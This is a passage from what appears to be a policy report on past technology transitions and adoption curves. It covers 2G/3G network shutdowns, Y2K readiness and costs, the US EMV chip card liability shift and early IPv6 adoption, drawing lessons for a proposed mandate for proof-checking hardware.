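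Meters that use 3G can drop back to 2G, so their deadline is the 2G shut-off. Ofgem's *4G Communications Hub only exchange site visits* (2026) uses 2033 as the date, but the UK government's *Next generation eCall in cars and light commercial vehicles* says that operators will switch off 2G in 2029 and 2030. If the earlier dates apply to meters too, the time left to replace their communications hubs falls by about half. Temporary arrangements are already hard to end. Citizens Advice describes about 46,000 households in northern Britain, 16,000 of them on prepayment, with hubs meant for another region. Their temporary 2G connections might need a further extension.

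In the European Union, the largest group at risk is cars with eCall, which automatically phones the emergency number 112 after a crash. The European Commission's *EU study informs of eCall service gaps as 2G/3G networks shut down* (2026) estimates that 64 million vehicles could lose eCall, and expects no retrofit to be on sale before 2030. Euro Security's *NG eCall* reports that Germany's operators closed 3G in 2021 and that Telekom will end 2G in June 2028. According to the same article, Vodafone will end 2G in September 2028 but keep it open for eCall until 2030, and O2 had not set a date.

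The 4G and 5G version of the safety device becomes mandatory in all new cars only on 1 January 2027, according to a study for the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management. A car sold in December 2026 could therefore have an older version that works for only about four years if Vodafone keeps to its shut-off timetable. Alarm installers made the same mistake of fitting equipment for a network that would soon close before 2008, and American carmakers were still using 3G in the 2021 model year. The FCC's tuner rule for new televisions avoided this problem.

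Some phones in Europe have much the same fault as those in Australia. The European Emergency Number Association (EENA, 2025) blames incompatibilities between some phones and 4G emergency calling, not the closures directly, and says it warned the Commission in 2022 and 2024. EENA (2026) called in January for operators to delay the closures, and in June it asked the Commission to enforce existing law on access to emergency services. That month the body of European telecoms regulators (BEREC, 2026) said it was still not definitively known which devices would fail on which networks. BEREC also had indications that shops were still selling affected phones.

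### Who chose the date

| Closure | Who set the date | Notice | Postponements |
|---|---|---|---|
| US analogue, 2008 | The FCC set the earliest date | 5.5 years | None; the FCC refused two requests |
| Telstra's CDMA network, 2008 | Telstra, with the minister's permission | Not known | The minister withheld permission at first |
| AT&T 3G, 2022 | Operator | At least 3 years | None, though some devices could roam |
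| Verizon 3G, 2022 | Operator | About 6 years | From 2019 to 2020, then to 2022 |
| Telstra 3G, 2024 | Operator, under political pressure | 5 years | Twice in 2024 |

Operators' own dates slipped too, and Verizon's slipped by more than any other in the table, though no regulator ordered the delay. The strictest government control was over CDMA, an older Australian network. A 2007 condition in Telstra's licence required it to keep CDMA running until the minister was satisfied that the replacement offered equivalent coverage and services, and the minister made it wait until April 2008. The government could have imposed a similar condition on the 3G shutdown in 2024 but didn't. The Australian Government's *Shutdown of the 3G mobile network* calls the delays voluntary, and the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Department's supplementary submission to the Triple Zero service outage Senate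 inquiry* (2026) calls the closure a commercial decision. Even the 2007 condition covered only the network and its services, so Telstra could have met it while thousands of old alarms still depended on CDMA.

### What the counts miss

Operators tend to judge readiness by traffic or customers, and neither measure shows how many embedded devices still use the network. AT&T said 3G carried less than 1 percent of its mobile data just before the closure. The traffic from some 2 million alarms could easily fit within that share, because an alarm sends hardly any data until something goes wrong.

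Counting devices directly is harder. Telstra could detect devices on its 3G network but often couldn't identify them. AICC's figure covered its own industry's alarms and left out school bus trackers, offenders' ankle monitors and emergency systems in older cars. AICC also had a reason to overstate the number because it wanted the shut-off delayed, but AT&T doesn't seem to have offered a competing figure.

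All these numbers are forecasts of who would lose service. Nielsen kept counting unready homes after the television shut-off, but nobody seems to have done the same for alarms, so we don't know how many lost their connection in 2008 or 2022. A business group warned the Australian committee that some fire alarms would no longer reach the fire brigade and that the affected businesses were largely unaware of this. A failure like that is recorded only if there is a fire and someone investigates why no call went out.

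After a mandate for proof-checking hardware, legacy devices would be even harder to count than they are after a cellular shut-off. When a network shuts down, unregistered devices stop working, so some owners eventually notice and complain. An old DNA synthesiser would keep working, so its owner would have nothing to report.

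## Readiness surveys and failures around the year 2000

Television transmitters and phone networks stopped working because people switched them off, but the year 2000 failures would come from the date itself. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would read 00 as 1900, so they would go wrong after midnight on 31 December 1999 whether or not anyone had ordered a repair. Governments did order repairs to their own systems, and for two and a half years US federal agencies reported how many were ready. Once the date arrived, people could see how accurate those reports had been, which is seldom possible with readiness surveys.

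### The fault and its repairs

According to Brown and Campbell (1999), in *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, programmers began storing years as two digits in the 1950s and 1960s because memory was expensive and the year 2000 seemed far off. The practice lasted into the early 1990s. It caused errors when programs subtracted one year from another. In 1999, a program would calculate the age of someone born in 1940 as 99 − 40 = 59. In 2000, it would get 00 − 40 = −40, and might then stop, print nonsense or pass the error to another computer. Chips embedded in pumps and traffic lights had a milder version of the fault, because many of them timed things by subtracting one clock reading from another. Such a chip might fail only if it was timing something at midnight when 2000 began, and restarting it would often fix the problem.

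The most thorough repair was to expand the year field to four digits. Programmers had to find every date in the code and convert the stored data too. According to Archives of IT, one programmer could convert about 100,000 lines of code a year. At that rate, General Motors' 2 billion lines would have taken 20,000 years of work. The railway company Union Pacific similarly estimated that 100 people would need a year to convert its 12 million lines. An owner could also replace the whole system, which avoided the search for dates but meant buying or writing a new one.

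Windowing was quicker. The years stay at two digits, and the program guesses the century from a cut-off, the pivot year. With a pivot of 20, the program reads a stored year *y* as

2000 + y if y is less than 20, and 1900 + y otherwise.

A parking meter that refuses expired bank cards might store years as two digits. In 1999, an unrepaired meter would read a 2002 expiry date as 1902 and refuse the card. A meter repaired with a window of 1920 to 2019 would read it correctly and accept the card. In 2018, however, the repaired meter would read a 2021 expiry date as 1921 and refuse the card, so the repair would only have postponed the fault by twenty years. Windowing also causes errors from the start, because two digits can cover only a hundred years at a time. With this window, a program would read a pensioner's birth year of 1915 as 2015. Two programs with different pivots can also disagree,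 since 35 means 1935 if the pivot is 20 and 2035 if it is 50.

Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) cites a New Scientist estimate that 80 percent of repairs used windowing. Some of those windows ran out at the start of 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20* (2020) describes how parking meters stopped taking cards in New York, which has roughly 85,000 metered spaces. *The pull of the present* (2020) quotes a report that thousands of cash registers made by the Polish firm Novitus could not print receipts. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) reports that a wrestling game stopped working at midnight. It also mentions Splunk, a program for finding errors in computer systems. Its makers had found the fault in November and sent out a fix the same week.

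Windowing may not explain all of these failures. According to Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all*, New York said its card software "was configured to end" that January, which could describe a deliberate expiry date. The game was new, so it would have contained a 1990s repair only if it reused old code. If the 80 percent estimate is even roughly right, the failures people noticed in 2020 were few compared with the number of windowed systems. Most of those systems had presumably been retired by then, or had a later pivot or a second repair.

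### How ready the agencies were

The federal government started late. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing on the year 2000 problem in April 1996, and GAO added it to its list of high-risk areas in February 1997. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then collected regular counts from the 24 largest agencies. OMB first wanted every critical system repaired and in use by November 1999, and later brought the target forward to March 1999.

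| Count | Critical systems ready |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| End of March 1999 (target date) | 92% |
| May 1999 | 93% |
| November 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The first and last counts are from GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the May 1998 count from GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, and the March 1999 count from GAO (1999). The February and May 1999 counts are from the Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999), and the November count from Dorobek's *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (1999).

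Only 13 of the 24 agencies met the March target, but the last stage went remarkably quickly. The agencies took 21 months to get from 21 to 79 percent, then ten months to get from 79 to 99.9 percent. If they had continued along a logistic curve at the earlier pace, they would not have reached 99.9 percent until the autumn of 2002.

The agencies reported on their own systems and also decided which ones were critical, so a manager could have raised the reported completion rate by reclassifying a system that was behind. The total also included systems that had never needed repair, but this made little difference. Of the 6,190 critical systems in May 1999, 4,068 had needed repair, and 92 percent of those were finished, compared with 93 percent for the whole group.

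Events in January suggest that the counts were about right. The Defense Department lost the ability to process data from one satellite-based intelligence system and fully restored it on 3 January. A system that warns airports of dangerous low-level winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. GAO reports that most came from healthcare providers that had not upgraded their own systems, which OMB's count of federal systems did not cover.

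### What it cost, and what the owners left alone

Estimates of the cost vary widely, partly because people disagreed about what to include. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, collected several of the estimates below. The final federal figure comes from Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). The private-sector figure comes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which national governments set up under United Nations auspices.

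| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, December 1999 | US federal government, 1996–2000 | $8.4 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner, a consultancy | United States | $150–225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector worldwide | $200 billion |
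| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| A Newsweek journalist | World | $500 billion |

Gartner's highest figure for the United States alone exceeds the Center's figure for all private companies worldwide, so none of these totals is very reliable beyond its first digit. OMB's total is probably the most reliable. It excludes upgrades that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of repairs to state systems. Brown and Campbell, who wrote the Commerce Department's report, explain that the repairs themselves were fairly cheap. Most of the money went on finding the faults and testing the repaired systems, and some experts estimated that testing alone took up to half of it.

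Where finding faults was the main expense, triage was attractive, because an owner who could tolerate a breakdown could save money by waiting for one to show where the fault was. One survey found about 10 percent of businesses taking this approach, known as "fix on failure", for equipment with embedded chips. Firms generally divided their systems into critical and non-critical ones and left much of the non-critical group until the last minute or until after New Year. The federal government did much the same. John Koskinen, chair of the President's council on the problem, told Congress in November 1999 that "not every system will be fixed" in time (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999). OMB concentrated on 43 programmes that affected public health, safety or well-being, and asked agencies to demonstrate by the end of September that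 these worked from end to end.

The Senate committee found that most repairs outside the United States were temporary ones in which the owner set the computer's clock back.

Triage worked because failures in the non-critical systems did little damage. Triage would be much less useful for a safety component meant to stop attackers.

### Did the unprepared do worse?

Countries and firms all faced the same deadline, but some prepared thoroughly and others hardly at all. The economist John Quiggin treated this as a natural experiment and concluded that most of the money spent specifically on compliance had been wasted. The main example in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2004) is Italy, whose official body for the problem first met in February 1999 and whose repairs covered only critical systems. A British business group advised travellers to stay away from Italy, Germany and several other countries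 for five weeks around New Year. Much of Eastern Europe almost completely ignored the problem. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that about half of small and medium-sized American firms had not begun work in early 1999. None of these countries or firms suffered serious disruption.

Quiggin also argues that people could have known this beforehand. Gartner expected 35 percent of the failures to occur during 1999, as programs began handling dates in the following year. No critical system failed that year, so Quiggin concludes that the best forecast for 2000 was that none would. This is a good reason to lower the estimate, but probably not to zero. Brown and Campbell point out that the early errors tended to be in forecasting and scheduling, which an organisation can do without for a few days. Many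 of the most important systems had also been through repairs by then.

Defenders of the spending replied that the low spenders had less to lose. Barton reports that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, said countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on technology. Quiggin accepts this argument for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. The Cooperation Center's own figures also count against this defense. The Center compared 50 countries' spending after adjusting for how many automated systems each had, and the result still ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria, a 159-fold gap that differences in the number of systems cannot explain.

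Shared work explains more of it. In 1996 repairs to business software cost $1 to $2 a line, and analysts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. It fell to a few cents because automatic tools became so good at finding and correcting dates. If "a few" means three, a country that did all its work at the end paid between a thirtieth and a sixtieth of the early price. Late starters could also look up which devices other people had already tested, and multinational companies repaired the systems in their foreign offices and pushed local suppliers to do the same. Quiggin objects that this does not fit the official story, in which somebody had to check every device, and he asks why Australia didn't wait and copy Italy. Perhaps Australia could have, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the tools or tested the devices. Italy's good luck shows that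 much of the benefit of the early spending went to people who hadn't paid for it, not that the spending was useless.

Outsiders also missed some repairs. The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated how much repair work countries did in the last two months of 1999. This is plausible and fits the late surge in the federal counts, but nobody seems to have measured it. Many operators also had extra staff standing by or switched to manual operation for the night.

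Under-reporting is the weakest of the replies, although the facts behind it are sound. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center while reliable news services were reporting plenty. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman attributes this to embarrassment. In surveys, over 70 percent of companies said they had already had failures before 2000, nearly all unknown to the public. But a company can hide a failure only if it can fix it quickly. Hidden failures on this scale could not have included a national power cut, and they support Quiggin's case for fixing most things after they break.

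The faults were real. According to a Gulf Times article, 10 percent of Visa's card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999. Visa asked banks to stop issuing such cards and threatened fines of up to £10,000 a month until they corrected their systems. In a reply to Quiggin in *Y2K*, a look back after 25 years, a programmer who had worked on medical laboratory software described finding errors that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients. Quiggin does not dispute such cases and has always made an exception for critical systems. His complaint comes from sitting on the board of an organisation that mostly wrote reports, where official advice extended to checking the microwave ovens.

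The disagreement is therefore over how much of the total was wasted on devices such as microwave ovens. IDC estimated worldwide overspending at $70 billion, which is about a fifth of its estimate of the total and far less than Quiggin's "most". Waste was most likely in the search for faulty embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts expected 2 to 3 percent of these chips to fail, but tests at the end of 1999 lowered the figure to 0.001 percent. The owners of banking and benefits software had much better reasons to spend. Quiggin says that neither Australia nor the United States ever seriously evaluated the costs and benefits, and without such an evaluation any estimate of the wasted share is a guess.

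### Why the deadline held

Authorities often postpone deadlines they set themselves, but nobody could postpone 1 January 2000. The federal programme had both kinds of deadline. Eleven of 24 agencies missed OMB's March target, and the main consequence was more frequent reporting. Nearly every critical system was ready by 1 January, although the comparison is a little unfair because agencies had nine more months to work with. Still, OMB itself told GAO that a finite problem with a fixed deadline had been much simpler to deal with than computer security, where the threat keeps changing. Replacing today's encryption is harder in the same way, because nobody knows when that encryption will fail.

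Owners also bore the harm from their own failures. A bank that ignored the problem risked losing its records and customers, so it had reason to act even without inspections. Brown and Campbell say that the government deliberately insisted that each firm was responsible for its own repairs, so that firms would not rely on a rescue. Fear of lawsuits added to the pressure, and Quiggin thinks it added too much. Managers who recommended waiting would be blamed for any breakdown, but those who overspent could say that the spending had prevented one. These incentives got the work done on time, but they probably also produced much of the waste. A transition to proof-checking hardware would lack them, because an old machine would mostly harm people other than its owner.

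It also helped that most of the repair was to software. Once somebody had written a tool or a corrected program, thousands of others could copy it, which is why the price per line fell so far. The owner of a faulty embedded chip, however, usually had to replace the equipment around it. The New York Review of Books put the number of chips in the world's machinery at about 50 billion. Experts first expected a failure rate that would have made a billion or more of them faulty, but a few months later they settled on a rate that implied about 500,000. The year 2000 transition therefore doesn't show whether the world could replace a billion pieces of equipment by a fixed date.

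## Adoption curves for chip cards in the United States

American shops had little reason to replace old card readers, because when a shop took payment on a counterfeit card, the bank that had issued the real card usually covered the loss. Companies that ignored the year 2000 fault, by contrast, mostly risked their own records and customers. To give shops a reason to upgrade, the big card networks decided that from 1 October 2015, a shop that could not read chip cards would pay for some of the fraud itself. Visa announced its plan in August 2011, and Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed in 2012. No American law required chips, so a shop could keep swiping cards if it accepted the risk.

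### Why a stripe is easy to copy

A magnetic stripe holds the same unencrypted data every time someone swipes it, so a thief needs to read it only once. *The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Figliola, 2015), a briefing for Congress, describes the usual methods. Thieves attach a "skimmer" to a card reader, or break into a shop's computers and install a "RAM scraper", a program that copies card data from memory just before the system encrypts it. They then write the data onto another card, which a stripe reader accepts as if it were the original.

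The chip in a payment card produces a new code for each payment, which the issuing bank checks, so a thief who records one payment can't reuse its code. The standard, EMV, is named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, which developed it in the 1990s. The chip doesn't protect online payments, where no machine reads it. It also doesn't stop someone from using a stolen card, which is why many countries require a PIN as well. American credit cards required only a signature, and the networks dropped that requirement in 2018. American banks also kept the magnetic stripe on their chip cards so the cards still worked in old readers.

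### Who paid in each case

The table gives the general rule for a counterfeit card used in a shop, as described in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018).

| Bank's card | Shop's reader | Who paid before | Who paid from October 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe only | Stripe only | Bank | Bank |
| Stripe only | Chip | Bank | Bank |
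| Chip | Stripe only | Bank | Shop |
| Chip | Chip | Bank | Bank |

The liability rule changed only for chip cards in shops without chip readers, but this gave both banks and shops a reason to upgrade. A bank that issued a chip card no longer paid for counterfeits of it in shops that had not upgraded, so each new chip card increased the risk to those shops. Visa shifted only counterfeit losses. Mastercard, American Express and Discover also shifted losses from lost and stolen cards to whichever side had the weaker security, and they counted a chip with a PIN as more secure than a chip without one.

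Hayashi and her colleagues compared a year of payments before the shift with the year after it. Shops' losses on in-person signature payments rose sixfold as a share of sales. In the later year, shops lost about $900 per million dollars of swiped sales and about $2 per million dollars of chip sales. The gap mostly reflects the new rule, since banks generally paid for fraud on chip payments, so it doesn't measure how much fraud the chips prevented.

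### The curve, by three different counts

EMVCo, which maintains the chip card standard, publishes the share of in-person card payments made with a chip card at a chip reader. The figures below for 2015 and 2016 come from Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*. The rest come from Digital Transactions: *Chip Cards Make Gains, but the U.S. Still Lags* for 2017 and 2018, *The U.S. EMV Chip Card Count Surpasses 1 Billion* for 2019, and *EMV at 10* for 2024.

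| Year | In-person payments using a chip | Cards with a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2.0% | – |
| 2016 | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| 2017 | 41.2% | 58.5% |
| 2018 | 53.5% | 60.7% |
| 2019 | 63% | – |
| 2024 | 93.5% | about 68% |

EMVCo warns that its payment shares cover twelve months and so lag when chip use is changing quickly. The 2015 figure includes nine months before the liability shift. If we treat each share as a mid-year value, chip use passed 50 percent of payments in early 2018, about six and a half years after Visa's announcement. It probably reached 90 percent around 2023, about twelve years after the announcement.

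Chip adoption was slow in its last stage. A logistic curve through the 2016 and 2018 figures reaches 93.5 percent in 2021, three years earlier than chips did. Federal agencies repairing their computers for the year 2000 had sped up towards the end, but they faced a date on which their old systems would fail, while shops' old card readers kept working.

The share of shops accepting chip cards gives another adoption curve. Visa (2019) counted 392,000 locations accepting them in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019, which it said was 80 percent of American storefronts. If the total number of storefronts hardly changed, the 2015 share was about 8 percent. Visa counted a location if it had completed a chip transaction in the previous 30 days, so a big shop could count even if most of its tills still read only magnetic stripes.

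These counts give quite different completion times. More than half of cards had chips by the end of 2016. Chip payments overtook other in-person card payments by value in 2017, according to Federal Reserve data in PaymentsJournal's *how did chip authenticated payments fair in 2017* (2018). They overtook them by number in 2018. At first, chips were far more common on cards than in payments, because a chip payment also needs a shop with a working chip reader. By 2024 nearly all payments used chips, although almost a third of cards still lacked one. Many of those cards are probably unused. In June 2019, 72 percent of Visa's American cards had chips, and those cards accounted for 99 percent of its payment volume.

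The measured share of chip payments also depends on which shops are counted. Woodward's *As EMV Takes Hold, Chip-On-Chip Transactions Hit 46% of Payments at CardFlight* gives the share for one company that provides mobile card readers. The following month, chips handled only about 11 percent of Visa's American transactions.

The share of transactions made by chip is probably the most useful measure of adoption for payment cards, since an idle card without a chip does little harm. But the number of machines would matter more for proof-checking hardware, because an attacker could bring an idle machine without it back into use.

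Nearly all these figures come from companies that wanted the migration to look successful. Six card networks own EMVCo and supply its numbers, and Visa was reporting on its own programme. At least one fairly independent source fits EMVCo's curve well. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025) used Federal Reserve data to put the chip share in 2022 at nearly 90 percent for credit cards and ordinary debit cards, and at 60 percent for prepaid debit cards.

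### Queues, debit rules and lawsuits

Most shops were not ready by the deadline. Figliola cites one survey in which 25 percent of retailers were prepared and another in which 44 percent were. Estimates of the total cost of the switch ran from $6 billion to $8 billion, with shops likely to pay three quarters of it. Digital Transactions later put spending by shops, banks and ATM operators at $10.5 billion.

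After buying a chip reader, a shop could not take chip payments until its setup passed certification tests. Certifying a simple terminal might take three to four weeks, but a full till system took four to six months in 2015, because its software, hardware and payment processing often came from three different companies. Medium-sized shops had the most trouble. The smallest tended to use simple terminals, and Hayashi and her colleagues think processors may have given the largest priority. While a shop waited for certification, it was as liable as one that had not bought the equipment.

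Figliola reports that about a third of card readers were chip-compliant by September 2014, but Visa's count implies that only about 8 percent of shops were accepting chip cards a year later. Large chains own many readers, which would account for some of the difference, but a lot of the new equipment was evidently not yet in use. The queue may help explain why.

In 2016 the networks simplified the tests and limited the fraud losses that banks could pass on to shops. From July, banks had to absorb losses from counterfeit Visa payments of less than $25, and from October, any losses on an account after the first ten fraudulent payments. Both limits ran until April 2018.

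Debit cards had a separate problem. Federal rules require every debit card to work on at least two unaffiliated networks, so that shops have a choice, but Visa and Mastercard controlled the chip software and could have kept the smaller debit networks off the chip. Figliola dates the agreement to share the software to July 2013, while Hayashi and her colleagues say that a series of one-to-one agreements began in February 2014. The 2013 agreement may have been one in principle. Retailers were also suing the central bank over the cap on debit card fees until January 2015, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Figliola estimates that banks lost more than three years of planning time for debit cards because of the case and the other disputes.

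More lawsuits followed the shift. *Competition and Coordination* (Maniff 2017) describes complaints by Walmart, Kroger and Home Depot that the networks were stopping them from promoting PINs, and so from exercising their right to choose a debit network. In March 2016 B&R Supermarket, a Florida retailer, accused all four networks of conspiring to move billions of dollars of losses onto shops by adopting nearly identical rules on the same day. The networks replied that each had its own reasons to want safer cards and that a shared date was less confusing. According to Digital Transactions' *Another Merchant Lawsuit Settlement Is Reached, This One on EMV-Related Chargebacks*, two of the retailers had received 220 chargebacks (payments that the bank takes back from the shop) in nine months and blamed the shift for 212 of them.

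The networks settled for $231.7 million while denying wrongdoing, and American Banker's *Visa, Mastercard settle merchant suit for nearly $200M* notes that the liability rule remains in force. The court gave final approval in April 2026, according to *Credit Card Chip Settlement*, a page by the shops' lawyers, Robbins LLP. That was more than ten years after the shift, so the case can't have slowed it much. The earlier lawsuit over debit fees is the better example of litigation that caused delay.

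### The fuel pumps

Visa's deadline for fuel pumps was October 2017, two years later than for shops. An old pump might need replacing before it could take a chip reader, which meant bringing in specialists and breaking up concrete. Krebs on Security (2016) reported costs of more than $10,000 a pump in some cases. The convenience stores' trade association expected the change to cost about $30,000 a store, and possibly more than $4 billion across the industry.

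Around the start of December 2016, Visa moved the date for fuel stations from 2017 to October 2020. It said that five years after its announcement there was still not enough approved hardware and software for most stations to upgrade by 2017, and that skimming at pumps made up only 1.3 percent of American card fraud. But skimming was growing quickly in some places, such as Arizona, which recorded more attacks at fuel stations in August 2016 than in all of 2015. Thieves opened the pumps with stolen master keys or bribed someone to let them in, and some of their skimmers sent the card data by Bluetooth, so they didn't have to come back for it.

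The pandemic then led the networks to postpone the date again, to April 2021. Industry groups asked for another extension that month, but the networks refused. The shift took effect on Saturday 17 April, nearly ten years after Visa's announcement. Convenience Store News' *What to Do If You Missed the EMV Deadline* (2021) reports a survey in which 48 percent of fuel merchants were compliant on the day. Half of the others expected to be compliant by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 74 percent. The survey came from ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software, and covered merchants with 45,000 stations between them. The survey counted merchants, so the share of compliant pumps could have been rather different.

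Convenience Store News gives the original pump deadline as October 2015, but that was probably the deadline for shops. Visa said it had set a later date for pumps from the start, and in November 2015 Figliola was already giving that date as 2017.

The shortage of parts and technicians that justified the first postponement continued in 2021, despite the extra three and a half years. Postponing the deadline may even have prolonged the shortage, because station owners had little reason to order early if the date might move, and manufacturers had little reason to build stock without orders.

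After the deadline, a station without chip readers could send risky customers inside to pay, turn off card payment at the pump, or accept the fraud losses, which could grow. An executive at NCR, which makes payment equipment, predicted that as stations in high-fraud areas of Florida and Texas converted, thieves would move to stations that had previously had no trouble. A liability shift may therefore put more pressure on the remaining holdouts as others convert, if enough thieves seek them out.

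Comparing shops with fuel pumps gives a rough test of whether the liability shift caused the rise in chip payments. In shops, where the rule applied from 2015, 80 percent of storefronts accepted chip cards by June 2019. At the pumps, where the rule did not yet apply, fewer than half of merchants were ready almost two years later. We would expect this gap if the rule worked, but pumps cost more to upgrade than shops, where a chip reader cost roughly $100 to $600, so they would probably have lagged under any rule.

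Shops were also under other pressures to switch. Fraud and data breaches were increasing, and American travellers were having trouble paying with stripe cards abroad. New readers also accepted contactless cards and phones, which became much more popular during the pandemic. The adoption curve doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The rule was probably a large part of the reason for the jump from 2 to 41 percent in two years, since the jump started so close to October 2015. It is much less clear how much of the later rise, from 63 percent in 2019 to about 90 percent in 2022, would have happened without the rule.

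### What happened to fraud

According to Visa, the value of counterfeit fraud fell by 87 percent at shops that had completed the upgrade and by 62 percent at all shops between the quarter ending in September 2015 and the quarter ending in March 2019. The overall rate of in-person fraud fell by 40 percent over the same period. The 87 percent figure is a poor guide to the total effect, because some thieves presumably moved to shops that still swiped cards.

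The Kansas City Fed's results are much less encouraging. They cover debit cards and separate the networks that traditionally used signatures, such as Visa and Mastercard, from those that traditionally used PINs, such as STAR and NYCE. The table gives fraud in basis points of the value of in-person payments.

| Type of debit card fraud | Networks | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit | Signature | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 |
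| Counterfeit | PIN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Lost or stolen | Signature | 1.6 | – | 4.5 |
| Lost or stolen | PIN | 1.1 | 1.6 | about 1.6 |
| All in-person | Signature | – | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| All in-person | PIN | – | 6.5 | 3.7 |

Visa's figures and the Kansas City Fed's could both be right. Visa's include credit cards and end in early 2019, and the Kansas City Fed also found that counterfeit fraud on the signature networks fell up to 2017. By 2021 that improvement had disappeared. The Kansas City Fed's levels are approximate because it had to estimate how large banks' debit payments divided between in-person and remote ones, but the error in that estimate would have to have grown considerably to explain the whole increase. A consultant quoted in Digital Transactions is plainly wrong, for American debit cards, to credit the shift with the "rapid near-elimination of counterfeit card fraud".

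The stripe probably explains much of this. A thief can put skimmed data on the stripe of a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When the reader can't read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe and accept the payment. The Kansas City Fed suggests that more skimming may explain some of the rise after 2017, though its direct evidence of a surge comes from 2022 and 2023. A proof-checking component would be open to the same trick if the machine kept working whenever the component seemed broken.

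Merchants came to bear more of the fraud losses. On the signature networks in 2021, they lost 7.9 basis points to in-person debit fraud, compared with 4.3 for banks and 2.5 for cardholders. The cardholders' share had jumped even though the regulations and network rules protecting them had not changed. The Kansas City Fed could only guess at the reason for the increase.

Thieves also moved online. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts total debit fraud, including remote payments, at 17.6 basis points in 2023, up from 7.8 in 2011. Remote fraud made up 54 percent of the 2023 total, and counterfeit cards made up 17.5 percent. The Federal Reserve attributes the shift to remote fraud to chips. Some of that shift would have happened anyway, since remote payments grew from about a tenth of debit transactions in 2009 to a third in 2023.

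### Countries that moved earlier

Britain began its migration in 2002 and had nearly finished by 2006. France announced a national rollout in 2003 and completed it by the end of 2006, but it had already launched its first chip cards in 1986. Mexico began in 2006 and Canada in 2008. Governments often led or required these earlier migrations. In 2018, chips handled 53.5 percent of in-person payments in the United States, compared with 97.3 percent in western and northern Europe, 93.8 percent in Canada, Latin America and the Caribbean, and 68.2 percent in Asia. The late American start explains most of that gap. Even so, the United States took about seven years after the liability shift to get close to 90 percent, while Britain's whole migration took about four.

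Converting last was expensive for the United States. Banks elsewhere had left magnetic stripes on their chip cards, so thieves could steal the data in Europe and use copied cards in America. Figliola reports that the United States had about half of the world's card fraud losses from 2003 onwards but only a quarter of its card payments. The order of conversion also mattered. Canada converted its credit cards before its debit cards, and thieves turned to debit cards so heavily that total card fraud barely fell.

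Some of these countries eventually had much less counterfeit fraud than the United States. In 2021, it was about 0.1 basis points on credit and debit cards in France and Australia, compared with 1.7 and 9.1 on the two kinds of American debit network. Those countries use PINs for credit cards as well as debit cards, which also helps against theft.

### Retiring the stripe

Mastercard is the only big network with a published date for eliminating the magnetic stripe. *Swiping left on magnetic stripes* (Hyman, 2026) gives its schedule.

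| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Banks in most markets may issue cards without a stripe |
| 2027 | American banks may do so too |
| 2029 | No new credit or debit card has a stripe |
| April 2029 | Card readers and cash machines in most of the world may stop accepting stripes |
| 2033 | No credit or debit card in use has a stripe |

Prepaid cards in the United States and Canada are exempt, and American card readers must keep accepting stripes even after April 2029. When American Banker contacted Visa for *What magstripe card extinction means for banks*, Visa had announced no plan to drop the stripe and said that some people and businesses still lacked chip technology. Mastercard should remove the last stripes from its ordinary cards 22 years after Visa's first announcement, but no date has been set for retiring the stripe entirely.

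The magnetic stripe remains on cards partly for fairly trivial reasons. Some cash machines need it to start a transaction, and some bank lobbies use it to unlock the door at night. The head of a merchants' association told American Banker about parking garage kiosks that can only swipe. If a bank removes the stripe before the garage replaces its kiosk, its customer may pay with another bank's card.

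## Adoption curves for IPv6

IPv6 is the replacement for IPv4, the internet's old addressing system. Engineers published the first IPv6 specification in 1995, but it took until 2026 for half of Google's users to connect over IPv6. No authority could order all the world's internet users to switch. A company that stays on IPv4 also loses very little by delaying, because nearly everyone who adopts IPv6 keeps IPv4 as well, whereas a shop that kept swiping cards after October 2015 had to cover some of the fraud itself. In 2005, 2010 and 2020, the US government ordered its own agencies to move to IPv6, so we can compare a mandate with a mostly voluntary move to the same technology.

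### Why the internet ran short of addresses

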